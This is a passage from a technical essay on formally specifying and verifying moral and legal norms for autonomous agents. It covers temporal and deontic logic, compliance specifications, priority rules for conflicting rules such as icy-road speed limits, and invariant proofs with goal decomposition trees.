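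Sifakis argues that trustworthy agency requires intentional action, not just behaviour. A designer could try to capture intention by adding a variable, *purpose*, and requiring G(dose given → purpose = pain relief). For the agents that Mermet and Simon verify, *purpose* could have a clear meaning, because a tree of explicit goals defines their behaviour and an engineer can trace an action to the goal it serves. Without such a link, satisfying the formula is little evidence of intention, because a program can do so by setting *purpose* to "pain relief" before every dose, whatever led to the dose.

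## Can temporal logic express an obligation?

Governatori doubted that temporal logic is suitable for representing norms at all, partly because agents can violate obligations without contradiction. He supported his case with a short fictional statute based on Australian privacy law. His translation of the statute into temporal logic is true of an illegal course of action.

### The Privacy Act

The statute has three sections:

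1. Nobody may collect personal information, unless a court order authorises it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information, unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Personal and medical information do not overlap under the Act. Suppose an organisation with no court order collects both kinds, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses collecting the personal information. But the organisation never had permission to collect it, so section 3 still prohibited collecting the medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

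In the translation, A means that the organisation collects personal information, B that it destroys this information unread, C that it has a court order, and D that it collects medical information. Governatori writes a lasting prohibition of A as G¬A, where ¬ means "not". He writes the permission to do A as FA, because deontic logicians usually define "permitted" as "not forbidden" and the negation of G¬A is equivalent to FA.

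Section 2 needs something more. It applies when the prohibition is in force and the organisation violates it, but "G¬A and A" is a contradiction, so a duty with that condition would never arise. Governatori therefore defines a new operator, ⊗. The formula ¬A ⊗ B is true if A never happens, or if A happens at some point and B happens then or later. The result is four formulas:

| | Formula | Intended meaning |
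|---|---|---|
| N1 | ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B) | Without a court order, collecting personal information is forbidden, but destroying it compensates |
| N2 | C → FA | With a court order, collecting personal information is permitted |
| N3 | G¬A → G¬D | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information |
| N4 | FA → FD | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information |

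The counterexample is a run with no court order (C), in which the organisation collects both kinds of information at one step (A and D) and destroys the personal information at the next (B). N1 is true because B follows A, and N2 is true because C is false. N3 is true because A happens, which makes G¬A false, and N4 is true because A and D both happen. The run satisfies all four formulas even though the organisation breaks the law.

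Governatori concedes that this refutes only one formalisation. He adds that standard deontic logic has the same problem. An organisation that compensates for a violation is still in a legal state, in a sense. If "permitted" means "true in at least one legal state", the violation therefore counts as permitted.

### Describing runs instead

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the mistake is using F, which means "will eventually happen", to express permission. An organisation that obtains a court order and then decides not to use it breaks N2, although it has done nothing illegal. One that collects personal information under a court order and never accesses medical records breaks N4. N3 is instead too weak, since it stops restricting D once the organisation is going to do A, which is when the restriction matters.

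Their alternative has no operators for obligation or permission. It sorts runs into three kinds, using formulas given here in slightly simplified form (∨ means "or"):

| Kind of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G(¬C ∧ A → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) |
| Violating | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))) |

In a fully compliant run, the organisation collects nothing without a court order. In a weakly compliant run, it illegally collects personal information at least once but destroys information after each time, and it never illegally collects medical information. Every other run is violating. The troublesome run is violating because it contains a state where D is true and C is false.

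The weak formula sets no deadline for the destruction, though Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would. *Reasoning about Normative Update*, an earlier paper by Alechina, Dastani and Logan, does include deadlines. It represents a norm as a record with four parts: a condition that triggers it, what it requires or prohibits, a deadline and a sanction. It uses temporal logic only to define when an agent has violated the norm, with a "since" operator that refers to earlier states in the run.

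Governatori had anticipated such a reply. He wrote that one could list the lawful runs and derive a specification from them, but that this would be useless. People would already have done the legal reasoning, and checking the system against a specification derived from its own lawful runs would always succeed. The objection about checking doesn't apply to Alechina and colleagues, who wrote their formulas from the text of the Act, so a badly designed system can violate those formulas.

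His complaint about legal reasoning is harder to answer. Section 3 makes one permission depend on another, but no formula in the table represents that link. Alechina and colleagues themselves worked out that a court order permits A, which in turn permits D, and wrote C into both prohibitions. If parliament later allowed organisations to collect personal information with a person's consent, section 3 would extend the permission to medical information, but the formulas would be wrong until somebody rewrote them.

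### Why no operator can be an obligation

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni argued in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that both sides were partly right. They distinguished building an operator that behaves like "it is obligatory that" from describing the runs in which nobody violates the obligation, and proved that such an operator is impossible.

No temporal formula can mean "the car must do at most 80 in the rain" and be true of exactly the runs that comply with this obligation. Suppose there were one, and consider a car that does 50 in the rain. The car complies, so the formula is true of its run. The formula's negation should mean that the car is not obliged to keep to 80 in the rain, which is a permission to go faster. No run can violate a permission, so the car complies with that too, and the negation is also true of its run. But a formula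 and its negation cannot both be true of the same run.

This proof works for any logic, temporal or not, in which a formula is either true or false of a run, but it requires truth to match compliance for permissions as well as obligations. Without that requirement, G(weather = rain → speed ≤ 80) would count as expressing the obligation, since it is true of exactly the compliant runs. But its negation means that the car exceeds 80 in the rain at some point, which is different from the limit not applying.

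Neufeld and colleagues therefore keep the formula but call it a compliance specification rather than an obligation. A compliance specification is true of exactly the runs that violate no rule in a given set. For a single obligation O(p|q), it is G(q → p). A run violates O(p|q) if it contains a state where q is true and p is false, and G(q → p) is true of exactly the runs with no such state. The conditional invariant for the icy road is also a compliance specification by this definition.

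Every run complies with a permission, so a separate compliance specification for it isn't worth writing. But a permission can make an exception to an obligation. If p is obligatory in general but the agent may omit it when r is true, the specification is G(¬r → p). The court order in the Privacy Act creates such an exception, so the ban on collecting personal information becomes G(¬C → ¬A).

### Finding the bad states

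Writing exceptions into conditions by hand gets harder as the rules multiply and depend on one another. Neufeld and colleagues automate this with a program that uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic for rules with exceptions. A defeasible rule yields its conclusion unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as a conflicting rule that takes precedence. The logic also has rules stating that one thing counts as another, for example that collecting wood counts as deforestation.

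Their algorithm starts with a list of labels, which are the basic facts that can be true or false in a state. For every combination of labels, a theorem prover works out what is obligatory. If something is obligatory but the prover cannot show that it is the case, the algorithm records a bad state. The compliance specification requires the agent to avoid every bad state.

The Privacy Act, without its section on destroying information, illustrates this. The labels A, C and D give eight possible states. In the four with a court order (C), the permissions override both prohibitions, so no state is bad. In the other four, both prohibitions stand, so a state is bad if A, D or both are true. Excluding these three bad states gives G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)), the formula Alechina and colleagues wrote for full compliance. If parliament added consent as a ground for collecting personal information, the designer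 would add a rule and run the program again. This would automate the legal reasoning that Governatori expected people to do, though somebody would still have to translate the statute into rules.

The specification must describe each bad state completely. Neufeld and colleagues print a formula that lists only the labels that are true in a bad state. For the state where A is true and both C and D are false, it gives G¬A, which forbids collecting personal information even with a court order. Listing the false labels as well corrects this.

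The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of labels, because each extra label doubles the number of combinations. Twenty labels have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. The theorem prover handles each combination quickly, in time proportional to the size of the rule set. A designer needs to run the algorithm only once, before training the agent.

Rules about actions need an extra step. If the rule is "stop at a red light", the label "red light" doesn't show whether the agent is stopping, so the algorithm classifies every state with a red light as bad. A follow-up algorithm adds each available action to the facts and runs the prover again. It then uses the operator X to describe the required or forbidden actions by the change they make from one state to the next.

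### If you kill, kill gently

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when an agent violates another obligation. In a standard example from philosophy, you ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. Neufeld and colleagues consider two ways of turning such a pair of duties into a compliance specification, and neither gives the intended result.

Full compliance means violating neither duty, which gives G(¬kill) ∧ G(kill → gentle). The second formula is true in any run without killing, so deleting the duty to kill gently leaves the specification equivalent. Similarly, suppose a car must do at most 30 on ice and must switch on its hazard lights if it goes faster. An engineer who proves that the car keeps to the limit has also proved that it obeys the rule about the lights, even if it has no hazard lights.

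An agent weakly complies if, whenever it violates a duty, it fulfils the backup duty that the violation triggers. G(kill → gentle) already describes all the weakly compliant runs, so the specification doesn't need a separate formula for the duty not to kill. Neufeld and colleagues prove this for cases where no other rule depends on the original duty being in force and the backup duty has no backup of its own.

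| Run | Fully compliant: G(¬kill) | Weakly compliant: G(kill → gentle) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is killed | Yes | Yes |
| A gentle killing | No | Yes |
| A brutal killing | No | No |

Weak compliance suits the Privacy Act, under which destroying the data is a legal defence. It does not suit a rule against killing, because a duty to kill gently if one kills does not make killing permissible.

The table suggests why a single formula cannot express both duties. A formula divides runs into two groups, but the duties together rank them at three levels. Checking the two formulas separately recovers the ranking. A designer who must supply just one formula, for example to a shield that blocks forbidden actions, has to choose which of the two distinctions to lose.

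### The Merchant

Neufeld and colleagues tested their specifications on a game they had made for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent is a merchant who crosses a forest, gathering wood and ore to sell at a market on the other side. Bandits attack in the dangerous areas. The merchant can fight them, hand over its goods or try to escape, though escape always fails in the version they used. With no rules to obey, the merchant learned to take the route with the most resources and fight the bandits.

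One set of rules makes the merchant environmentally friendly. Picking up wood counts as deforestation, but the merchant may do it if it isn't already carrying any. The algorithm turned this into a formula that allows one piece of wood. The best route under the formula was the same as under a normative supervisor, a separate program that filters the merchant's actions during play. The merchant still cut down trees whose wood it had to leave behind, because the game rewards cutting them.

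A stricter version also counts cutting down a tree as deforestation, and permits it whenever picking up wood is permitted, so one permission depends on another, as in the Privacy Act. The algorithm again produced the intended route, but the formula was too broad. It defines cutting down a tree as being at a tree in one state and at a piece of wood in the next. This also covers walking from a tree to a neighbouring square where wood is already on the ground, so the formula would forbid a merchant carrying wood from taking that harmless step.

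The other set of rules makes the merchant a pacifist. It must keep out of dangerous areas, but if it enters one, it must negotiate by giving up its goods. On this map, the merchant has to cross one dangerous area, and a more rewarding route also crosses a second. Under full compliance, the merchant can never leave home. Under weak compliance, its best route goes through both dangerous areas, because the formula doesn't forbid entering them. The supervisor, which can choose the lesser evil at each step, produced the behaviour that Neufeld and colleagues wanted.

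Neufeld and colleagues chose the best compliant routes for the specifications by hand, because the software for building shields was still under development. The game is good evidence of what the formulas allow and forbid, but it doesn't show that a learning agent would find those routes.

### Newer approaches

Recent deontic logics differ mainly in where they represent norms. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) treats norms as rules of inference, each with conditions for when it may be applied. In an example borrowed from Plato, you ought to return what you have borrowed, but not a weapon whose owner has since gone mad. The owner's madness can be attached to the rule as a condition that blocks it.

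*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a program's solutions represent possible worlds. It translates "if Q, then p is obligatory" into a constraint that excludes any world where Q is true but p cannot be derived. The constraint is much like a compliance specification in another notation. "It is obligatory that Q implies p" becomes the same constraint, although Q concerns the actual world in the first sentence and an acceptable world in the second.

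Logics with a dedicated obligation operator still produce paradoxes of their own. José Carmo and Andrew Jones have been revising a set of axioms for contrary-to-duty obligations since 1997. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, derives an absurd result from their 2022 version, with a proof checked by computer. Suppose that a student whose grade is A or B ought to get an A, and that one whose grade is C or D ought to get a C. The argument then runs as follows:

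1. In each of these two situations, it is also true that the grade ought to be "A or C", because only one of the two grades is available.
2. The axioms allow the situations to be combined, so a student whose grade is A, B, C or D ought to get "A or C".
3. An obligation persists when the options narrow, as long as it can still be fulfilled. A student who can no longer get an A, and whose grade is B, C or D, therefore still ought to get "A or C".
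4. With A ruled out, this means that the student ought to get a C, even though a B is available.

The strongest version of the 1997 axioms is no better. Kjos-Hanssen proves that the only substantive obligation it allows is to avoid one particular possible world.

Another approach is to attach numbers to norms. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) defines the obligatory actions as those with the highest expected value, given how desirable and how likely their outcomes are. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) gives each norm a weight and looks for the decision whose violations have the lowest total weight. Gentle killing needs no special treatment under this method. Not killing violates no norms, killing gently violates one, and killing brutally violates two, so the options rank in that order for any positive weights.

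Conditional norms are basic statements in Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, so a norm doesn't become true just because its condition is false. The logic can also make a norm depend on what an agent believes. One norm might forbid a car to pull over to the right if it believes a cyclist is there, while a stricter norm forbids this if the car cannot rule out a cyclist. Only the stricter norm applies to a car that is unsure. However, the logic has no temporal operators, so it cannot directly express that an organisation must destroy data after collecting it.

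Penalties also work with temporal logic. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) returned to the Merchant in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, this time with agents that learned under the rules. They found that rewarding an agent for satisfying G(q → p) can backfire, because the formula is also true when the rule isn't in force. The agent dawdles because it collects the reward at every step for doing nothing wrong.

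In a small example with a ban on cutting trees, the reward per step would have to exceed about 103 points for obeying to score higher than cutting the tree, but stay below about 60 points for going to market to score higher than lingering among the bandits. No reward per step meets both conditions, so the agent is instead penalised when F(q ∧ ¬p) becomes true, which happens only when it breaks the rule.

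Each rule has its own formula and penalty, so the agent can still distinguish between breaking one duty and breaking two. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) adds formulas for permissions, which describe when an agent is exempt from an obligation. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) uses the same kind of penalties to train neural networks to play Pac-Man. It restates the 2022 result that no temporal formula faithfully models an obligation, and uses temporal logic only to detect violations.

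## What should an agent do when two rules conflict?

On an icy highway, Mermet and Simon's rule of caution (at most 30 km/h) conflicts with their rule of respect for other drivers (at least 80 km/h). If a designer writes both rules as invariants, every design that can reach an icy highway fails the check, however sensibly the car behaves there. The designer has to decide which rule prevails, then find a formula that a car following this decision can satisfy.

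### Priority rules

Mermet and Simon write the decision as a priority rule, which pairs conditions with rankings of the moral rules. Each condition concerns variables that the agent can perceive. "Caution always comes before respect" needs only one pair, and its condition is *true*:

{(true, {(1, caution), (2, respect)})}

A priority rule is a partial function from conditions to rankings, meaning that some conditions may have no ranking. Each ranking orders all the moral rules without ties.

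The ranking can change with the circumstances. In one of Mermet and Simon's examples, caution comes first "only in case of surgery", so the car would drive fast on ice except when somebody needed an operation. This is probably a slip, because in the 2017 version by Bonnet and colleagues, caution normally comes first and respect outranks it when the car is on its way to the emergency department.

A ranking doesn't describe any state of the car, so a prover cannot check it directly. Mermet and Simon therefore transform the moral rules and their ranking into ordinary invariants. For two rules that restrict the same variable, the invariants require the following:

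1. If the higher rule applies, the agent keeps it.
2. If only the lower rule applies, the agent keeps that one.
3. If both apply and some value satisfies both, the agent chooses such a value.

Here is the result for the icy highway when caution always comes first, with "ice" short for weather = ice and "highway" for lane = highway:

| Requirement | Formula | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ice → speed ∈ {0…30} | ice → speed ≤ 30 |
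| 2 | ¬ice → (highway → speed ∈ {80…130}) | highway ∧ ¬ice → speed ≥ 80 |
| 3 | ice ∧ highway → (if {0…30} and {80…130} overlap, speed is in the overlap) | Always true, since they don't overlap |

The car must therefore satisfy both G(ice → speed ≤ 30) and G(highway ∧ ¬ice → speed ≥ 80), which do not conflict in any state.

If the ranking is reversed for emergencies, only one of the three situations changes:

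| | Ordinary journey | On the way to the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Ice, not on a highway | at most 30 | at most 30 |
| Highway, no ice | at least 80 | at least 80 |
| Icy highway | at most 30 | at least 80 |

The third requirement matters when the rules are compatible. If the highway minimum were 20 instead of 80, it would keep the car between 20 and 30 on an icy highway, whereas the first requirement alone would let the car drive at 5. But with a minimum of 80, the rules conflict and the minimum no longer applies at all. The car may drive at 30, the closest permitted speed to 80, or park in the middle of the highway. A designer who wants the car to go as fast as the ice permits has to add a rule for that.

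A worse problem is that the toy car still can't keep these invariants, because it can't drop from 80 to 30 in the single step at which ice appears. The transformation has removed the conflict within each state, but not between one state and the next. The braking version of the ice rule would solve this if the designer paired it with a similar version of the minimum-speed rule, requiring the car on a highway without ice to accelerate until its speed is 80.

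The third requirement can also go wrong when a rule has several clauses, because Mermet and Simon compare the clauses two at a time. Suppose the higher rule allows the values 1 and 3, and the lower rule has two clauses that both apply. The first allows 1 and 2, and the second allows 2 and 3. The higher rule overlaps with the first clause only at 1 and with the second only at 3, so the agent would have to choose 1 and 3 at once, which is impossible. Yet each rule is consistent by itself, since the lower one allows 2. This problem can arise with lists of colours or answers, but not with ranges of speeds, because ranges that all overlap in pairs share a value. Combining all the clauses of a rule that apply before comparing it with the other rule avoids the problem.

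### A lie about a meeting

Mermet and Simon's longer example is also about agent C, who has to explain to A and B why a proposed day doesn't suit. C has one rule against hurting people and another in favour of giving the true reason, and the first always has priority. Two of the four possible reasons would hurt A: that C has a date with A's wife, and that A is bad at organising meetings. A third, that C had an accident in a car borrowed from B, would hurt B. The fourth, that C is ill, would hurt nobody.

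Both rules apply all the time, so the second requirement is never triggered. The first requirement allows C to tell A only "I am ill" or "I had an accident in B's car". The third requires C to tell the truth when either statement is true. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) gives the corresponding formulas for B, which lead to the last column below.

| True reason | What C may tell A | What C may tell B |
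|---|---|---|
| Date with A's wife | Ill, or accident in B's car | The truth |
| Ill | The truth | The truth |
| A organises meetings badly | Ill, or accident in B's car | The truth |
| Accident in B's car | The truth | Any of the other three reasons |

C lies only when the truth would hurt the listener, as Mermet and Simon intended. But the table also permits odd behaviour. If C has crashed B's car, it may falsely tell B that it has a date with A's wife. If C does have the date, it must tell B about it but tell A something else, and B may well pass the news on.

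This happens because the transformation treats the answer to A and the answer to B as separate variables and produces a separate formula for each. If both answers had to be the same, C would have to say "I am ill" every time, because only that reason hurts neither listener. C would then be lying to both of them in three cases out of four.

### Overlaps and gaps

Mermet and Simon's definition allows two conditions in a priority rule to be true at once. Suppose a designer puts respect first when the car is taking a patient to hospital, and caution first when a child is on board. If the patient is a child and the highway is icy, the car must do at least 80 and at most 30, and no design can satisfy both requirements.

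The opposite mistake, which is easier to miss, is to leave the speed unrestricted when the car has neither a patient nor a child on board. Every formula that the transformation produces begins with one of those two conditions, so when both are false, every formula is true at any speed. The car may then drive at 130 on any icy road, including roads where the two moral rules never conflicted. A prover will still report success, because the formulas hold.

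Engineers have had an automatic check for both mistakes since the 1990s. Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw (1996), in *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, describe a tool for tables that define a system's outputs under different conditions. It tests two properties:

- Disjointness: no two conditions can be true together, so c₁ ∧ c₂ is always false.
- Coverage: at least one condition is true in every case, so c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ … is always true.

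The tool found missing and ambiguous cases in the specification of a medium-sized US Navy application, even though two independent teams had already reviewed it systematically. The conditions "patient on board" and "no patient on board" pass both tests, while "patient on board" and "child on board" fail both.

The conditions don't have to be disjoint, since overlapping conditions do no harm if they lead to the same ranking. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, use a looser test for an agent that runs a smart home. Each context, such as night or fire, changes some of the values in the agent's ethical model. If two contexts can occur together, they must agree on any value that both change. For example, a fire can break out at night, but the two contexts are consistent because only the fire context changes the value assigned to leaving the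 house. Dennis and colleagues leave contexts that disagree to further work.

The test can be looser still for Mermet and Simon's rules. As the table for emergencies shows, the two rankings give different speeds only on an icy highway, so opposite rankings cause a contradiction only if both priority conditions can be true there. The designer can also limit the effect of a gap by leaving those conditions out of the formulas for the other two situations, so that the ice rule always applies when no other rule conflicts with it. To do this, the designer must know where the rules clash. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a tool that finds such clashes and identifies the rules involved.

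### Ranking values instead of rules

Bonnet and colleagues label each moral rule with the value behind it, and they made the priority rule rank these values instead of the rules. The ice rule belongs to prudence and the highway minimum to respect, so ranking prudence above respect ranks the ice rule above the minimum. The transformation then works as before.

This saves work when there are many rules, because the designer can place a new rule in the order just by deciding which value it serves. But it is also cruder, because if prudence comes before respect, a prudence rule against scratching the paintwork overrides every respect rule, including serious ones.

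Bonnet and colleagues assume that rules with the same value don't conflict. They think such conflicts are unlikely to matter but say that somebody should check. It is easy to think of one. "Drive at 30 or less on ice" and "do not brake on ice" are both prudent, but a car that reaches ice at 90 cannot follow both. For such cases, Bonnet and colleagues suggest adding priorities among the rules that share a value.

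They also take the order of the values as given and don't address where it comes from. Their formulas cover two rules, but they say the method extends to any number. One natural extension is to start with the options that the highest rule allows and go down the ranking, applying each rule unless it would leave no options. On an icy highway, a third rule setting a minimum speed of 20 would then still apply, even though the minimum of 80 had been skipped.

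### Writing the exception into the context

A designer can avoid priorities by adding exceptions to the rules. French law, for example, applies its minimum speed only when there is enough grip.

Mermet and Simon's transformation produces much the same result. Its second formula, highway ∧ ¬ice → speed ≥ 80, is the minimum speed with an exception for ice. In their example of two traffic lights, the rule "this light is always green" similarly becomes "this light is green when the other one is red". If the ice rule later covers spilled oil as well, running the transformation again adds oil to the exceptions of the minimum, whereas a designer who writes exceptions by hand has to remember to add it. With 20 rules, there are 190 pairs that might need such changes.

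Hand-written exceptions can also be too vague to express as a formula. An article of the French highway code forbids drivers to hinder others by going abnormally slowly "sans raison valable" (without a valid reason). The transport ministry cited this article, which also sets the minimum speed, in its reply to Rosso-Debord (2008), *Question écrite n° 29327*. A court can decide afterwards whether a driver's reason was valid, but a programmer would have to list the valid reasons in advance.

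When an exception is part of the context, a car that does 30 on an icy highway hasn't broken the minimum speed limit, because the limit didn't apply. That seems right for this rule, but less clearly right for a rule against lying. If C deceives A to spare A's feelings, many people would say that C did something wrong for a good reason, but under the rule "never lie, unless the truth hurts", C did nothing wrong.

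A system can allow exceptions to its rules and still record when an agent breaks them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes a framework by Manas and Paschke that stores each basic rule separately from its layers of exceptions. For example, one basic rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception allows a car to cross it cautiously to pass a stalled vehicle. If the car does this, the system can record that the car broke the basic rule and that an exception justified it.

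### Comparing violations

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, do without exceptions. They propose that developers write selected moral values as properties a program can check, and use them both while an AI system is learning and when it chooses what to do. Each property has a priority, and the program compares the available actions as follows:

1. For each action, count the violated properties at every priority level.
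2. Starting from the highest level, find the first one where the counts differ.
3. Prefer the action with fewer violations at that level.

Priority numbers only rank the rules, so a rule with priority 100 isn't twice as important as one with priority 50. A single violation of a higher-priority rule outweighs any number of violations of lower-priority rules. Rulebooks for self-driving cars also rank rules and compare violations.

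In Drechsler and Plump's main example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth violates protection of life (priority 100), and giving false information violates truthfulness (priority 50). The program has no rule that permits lying to save a life, but it chooses the lie because truthfulness has the lower priority, and it still records the lie as a violation.

Applied to the icy highway, with a priority of 90 for caution and 50 for respect, the method gives this comparison of four speeds:

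| Speed | Caution (90) | Respect (50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kept | Violated |
| 30 | Kept | Violated |
| 50 | Violated | Violated |
| 80 | Violated | Kept |

The method selects the two slowest speeds, as Mermet and Simon's invariants do, and it also can't choose between them. A property is either violated or not, so stopping on the highway counts as no worse than driving at 30. But Drechsler and Plump's program reports the tie, so a person can choose or add a property that separates the two. The method also ranks the remaining speeds. If the car could do only 50 or 80, the method would select 80, whereas both speeds violate the invariant, which doesn't rank them.

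The priorities are the same in all circumstances, although Drechsler and Plump say that a fixed order may be too rigid and that later versions could let it depend on context. For the emergency journey, a designer could instead add a property, "get patients to hospital without delay", with a priority of 95. Driving at 30 would violate this property whenever a patient was on board, so the agent would choose 80 without any change to the order of the other two properties.

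Counting violations makes the result depend on how the designer divides up the rules. If caution and respect had the same priority, driving at 30 and driving at 80 would tie at one violation each. Splitting the ice rule into one for icy roads and another for icy bridges would then favour 30 on icy bridges, because driving at 80 there would break both.

Drechsler and Plump also let a designer declare a property hard. The program rejects an action that violates a hard property whenever some alternative violates no hard property. In their sample list, non-discrimination is hard and protection of life isn't. Their example is a choice between discriminating and causing a minor inconvenience, but the program would also let someone die rather than discriminate. They stress that the list is only an illustration, but it shows how easily a designer can give a rule absolute priority while thinking only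 of mild conflicts.

### Duties that depend on the losing rule

Whether the losing rule counts as broken can affect what the agent must do next. Suppose another rule, a contrary-to-duty obligation, requires any car that breaks the minimum speed on a highway to switch on its hazard lights. The lights would be useful on an icy highway, since other drivers may not expect a car doing 30.

| Method | Status of the minimum when the car does 30 on ice | Hazard lights required? |
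|---|---|---|
| Mermet and Simon's invariants | No longer applies | No |
| Exception in the context | Never applied | No |
| Manas and Paschke's layers | Broken, with a justification | Yes |
| Drechsler and Plump's comparison | Broken, but outranked | Yes |

With the first method, the designer's files still contain the original rules and their ranking, so a person can work out that the ice rule overrode the minimum speed. The invariants that the prover checks no longer contain this information. With either of the first two methods, a designer can make the hazard lights come on by describing the situation directly, as in G(highway ∧ speed < 80 → hazard lights on), without mentioning any violation.

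## How is an agent's design proved to keep a rule?

After settling which rule prevails, a designer has to show that the agent's design keeps the resulting set of invariants. Mermet and Simon do this by theorem proving. They don't use model checking because, as *Using GDT4MAS as a Formal Support for Engineering Multi-Agents* explains, the actions of several agents acting at once can interleave in so many ways that going through all the runs is usually not feasible.

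### Proof by induction

A designer can write Lamport's two tasks for proving an invariant as formulas, where I is the condition that must always hold and I′ is the same condition one step later:

- start → I
- I ∧ step → I′

Together, the two tests show that I holds in the first state of a run, therefore in the second, and so on, however long the run is. Logicians call a condition that passes both tests an inductive invariant. The rain rule was true of the capped car but not inductive, so its proof needed a stronger condition.

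Designers usually split the second formula by action. If a car can accelerate, hold its speed, brake or change lanes, they prove four formulas, one for each action. If they later give the car a fifth action, they must prove a fifth formula, but the other four proofs remain valid.

### Goal decomposition trees

Mermet and Simon's method, GDT4MAS (goal decomposition trees for multi-agent systems), generates these formulas from a description of the agent. The designer describes the environment by its variables and an invariant, and each type of agent by its own variables, an invariant and a tree of goals. The agent's main goal is at the root. Every goal has a plan, which is either a single action or a group of smaller goals joined by an operator such as "do these in order".

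Mermet and Simon's example is an agent that has to turn on the light in a room. It tries entering the room, because a photoelectric cell should detect it and switch on the light. The cell doesn't always work, so the tree also has a branch in which the agent uses the switch. For such cases, each goal that can fail has one formula for what is true if its plan succeeds and another for what is true if it fails. In *Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees*, Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini (2008) apply the same idea to actions. If a robot fails to open a door, the formula for failure is "the door is locked", so the robot learns this and can use it in the rest of the plan.

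A program then turns the tree into proof obligations. As Mermet and Simon (2019) explain in *Using Proof Failures to Help Debugging MAS*, these guarantee that:

- carrying out a plan achieves the goal it belongs to;
- whenever the agent comes to an action, the action's precondition is true;
- the action's effect achieves the goal it serves;
- the action preserves the agent's invariant and the environment's.

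The obligations are formulas of first-order logic, which can express statements about all numbers or all objects of some kind, so the speed need not be limited to a short list of values. A prover called PVS tries to prove them automatically. Each obligation is small and concerns one part of the tree, so a designer who changes one goal doesn't have to verify the whole tree again.

To verify a moral rule, the designer adds it to the invariant, and every action must then preserve it. The ice rule doesn't quite fit the 2008 version of the method because it links the car's speed to the weather. In that version, an agent's invariant may include only variables that no other agent can change, and the environment's invariant may include only the environment's variables. A designer can get round this restriction by counting the speed as part of the environment.

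### An obligation for accelerating

Suppose the toy car has an action, *accelerate*, that raises its speed by 10 km/h and is available at any speed up to 120. For the moment, suppose also that the weather cannot change during the action. To show that the action preserves the ice rule, the prover must derive the last line of this table from the other three:

| Part of the obligation | Formula |
|---|---|
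| The rule holds before the action | weather = ice → speed ≤ 30 |
| The action is available | speed ≤ 120 |
| The action's effect | speed′ = speed + 10 and weather′ = weather |
| To prove: the rule holds afterwards | weather′ = ice → speed′ ≤ 30 |

This can't be done. If the car is doing 30 on ice, the first three lines are true, but the car accelerates to 40 and the last line is false.

The designer therefore adds a guard, an extra precondition that blocks the action in some states. Here the guard is "weather = ice → speed ≤ 20". Suppose there is ice after the action. The weather hasn't changed, so there was ice before it too, and the guard implies that the speed was at most 20. Adding 10 gives at most 30, which proves the obligation.

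But the guard makes another obligation harder to prove. The action's precondition, which now includes the guard, must be true whenever the agent reaches the action. Suppose the tree has a goal "reach 80 km/h" whose plan is to accelerate eight times. On an icy road, the proof fails after the third acceleration from a standstill, when the car is doing 30 km/h. The designer has to add a branch to the tree for ice, in which the car holds its speed.

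### Ice at 100 km/h

The weather can change while the car is accelerating, and then the guard doesn't help. As on the icy highway, the toy car can't slow to 30 in the single step at which ice appears.

A real car has the same problem. Suppose its tyres allow it to slow by 1 m/s² on ice. It has to lose 70 km/h, or 19.4 m/s, which takes about 19 seconds and 350 metres:

| Seconds since the ice appeared | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19.4 |
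|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 100 | 82 | 64 | 46 | 30 |
| Distance travelled (m) | 0 | 126 | 228 | 304 | 351 |

The car violates G(weather = ice → speed ≤ 30) throughout this time. Better tyres would shorten the violation but couldn't prevent it, because the car is already going faster than 30 in the first state with ice. No controller can keep this invariant if it ever lets the car exceed 30 where ice can appear without warning.

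A designer could miss this and still get a successful proof. Mermet and colleagues let the prover assume that the environment's invariant holds at the start of every action. This is reasonable for variables that only agents can change, since every agent must preserve the invariant. But the weather changes by itself, and if the model contains no agent responsible for the change, no proof obligation covers it. The prover would then assume the ice rule holds at the start of each of the car's actions, including the one that begins at 100 km/h just after the road has frozen, and all the car's obligations could be proved.

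One remedy is to model the weather as another agent, with an action *freeze* that turns dry weather to ice and leaves the speed unchanged. To preserve the ice rule, *freeze* would have to guarantee a speed of at most 30. It doesn't, so the proof correctly fails.

### Repairing the rule

The designer has to change either the assumptions or the rule. Suppose here that the car always recognises ice when it sees it, since recognition is a separate problem.

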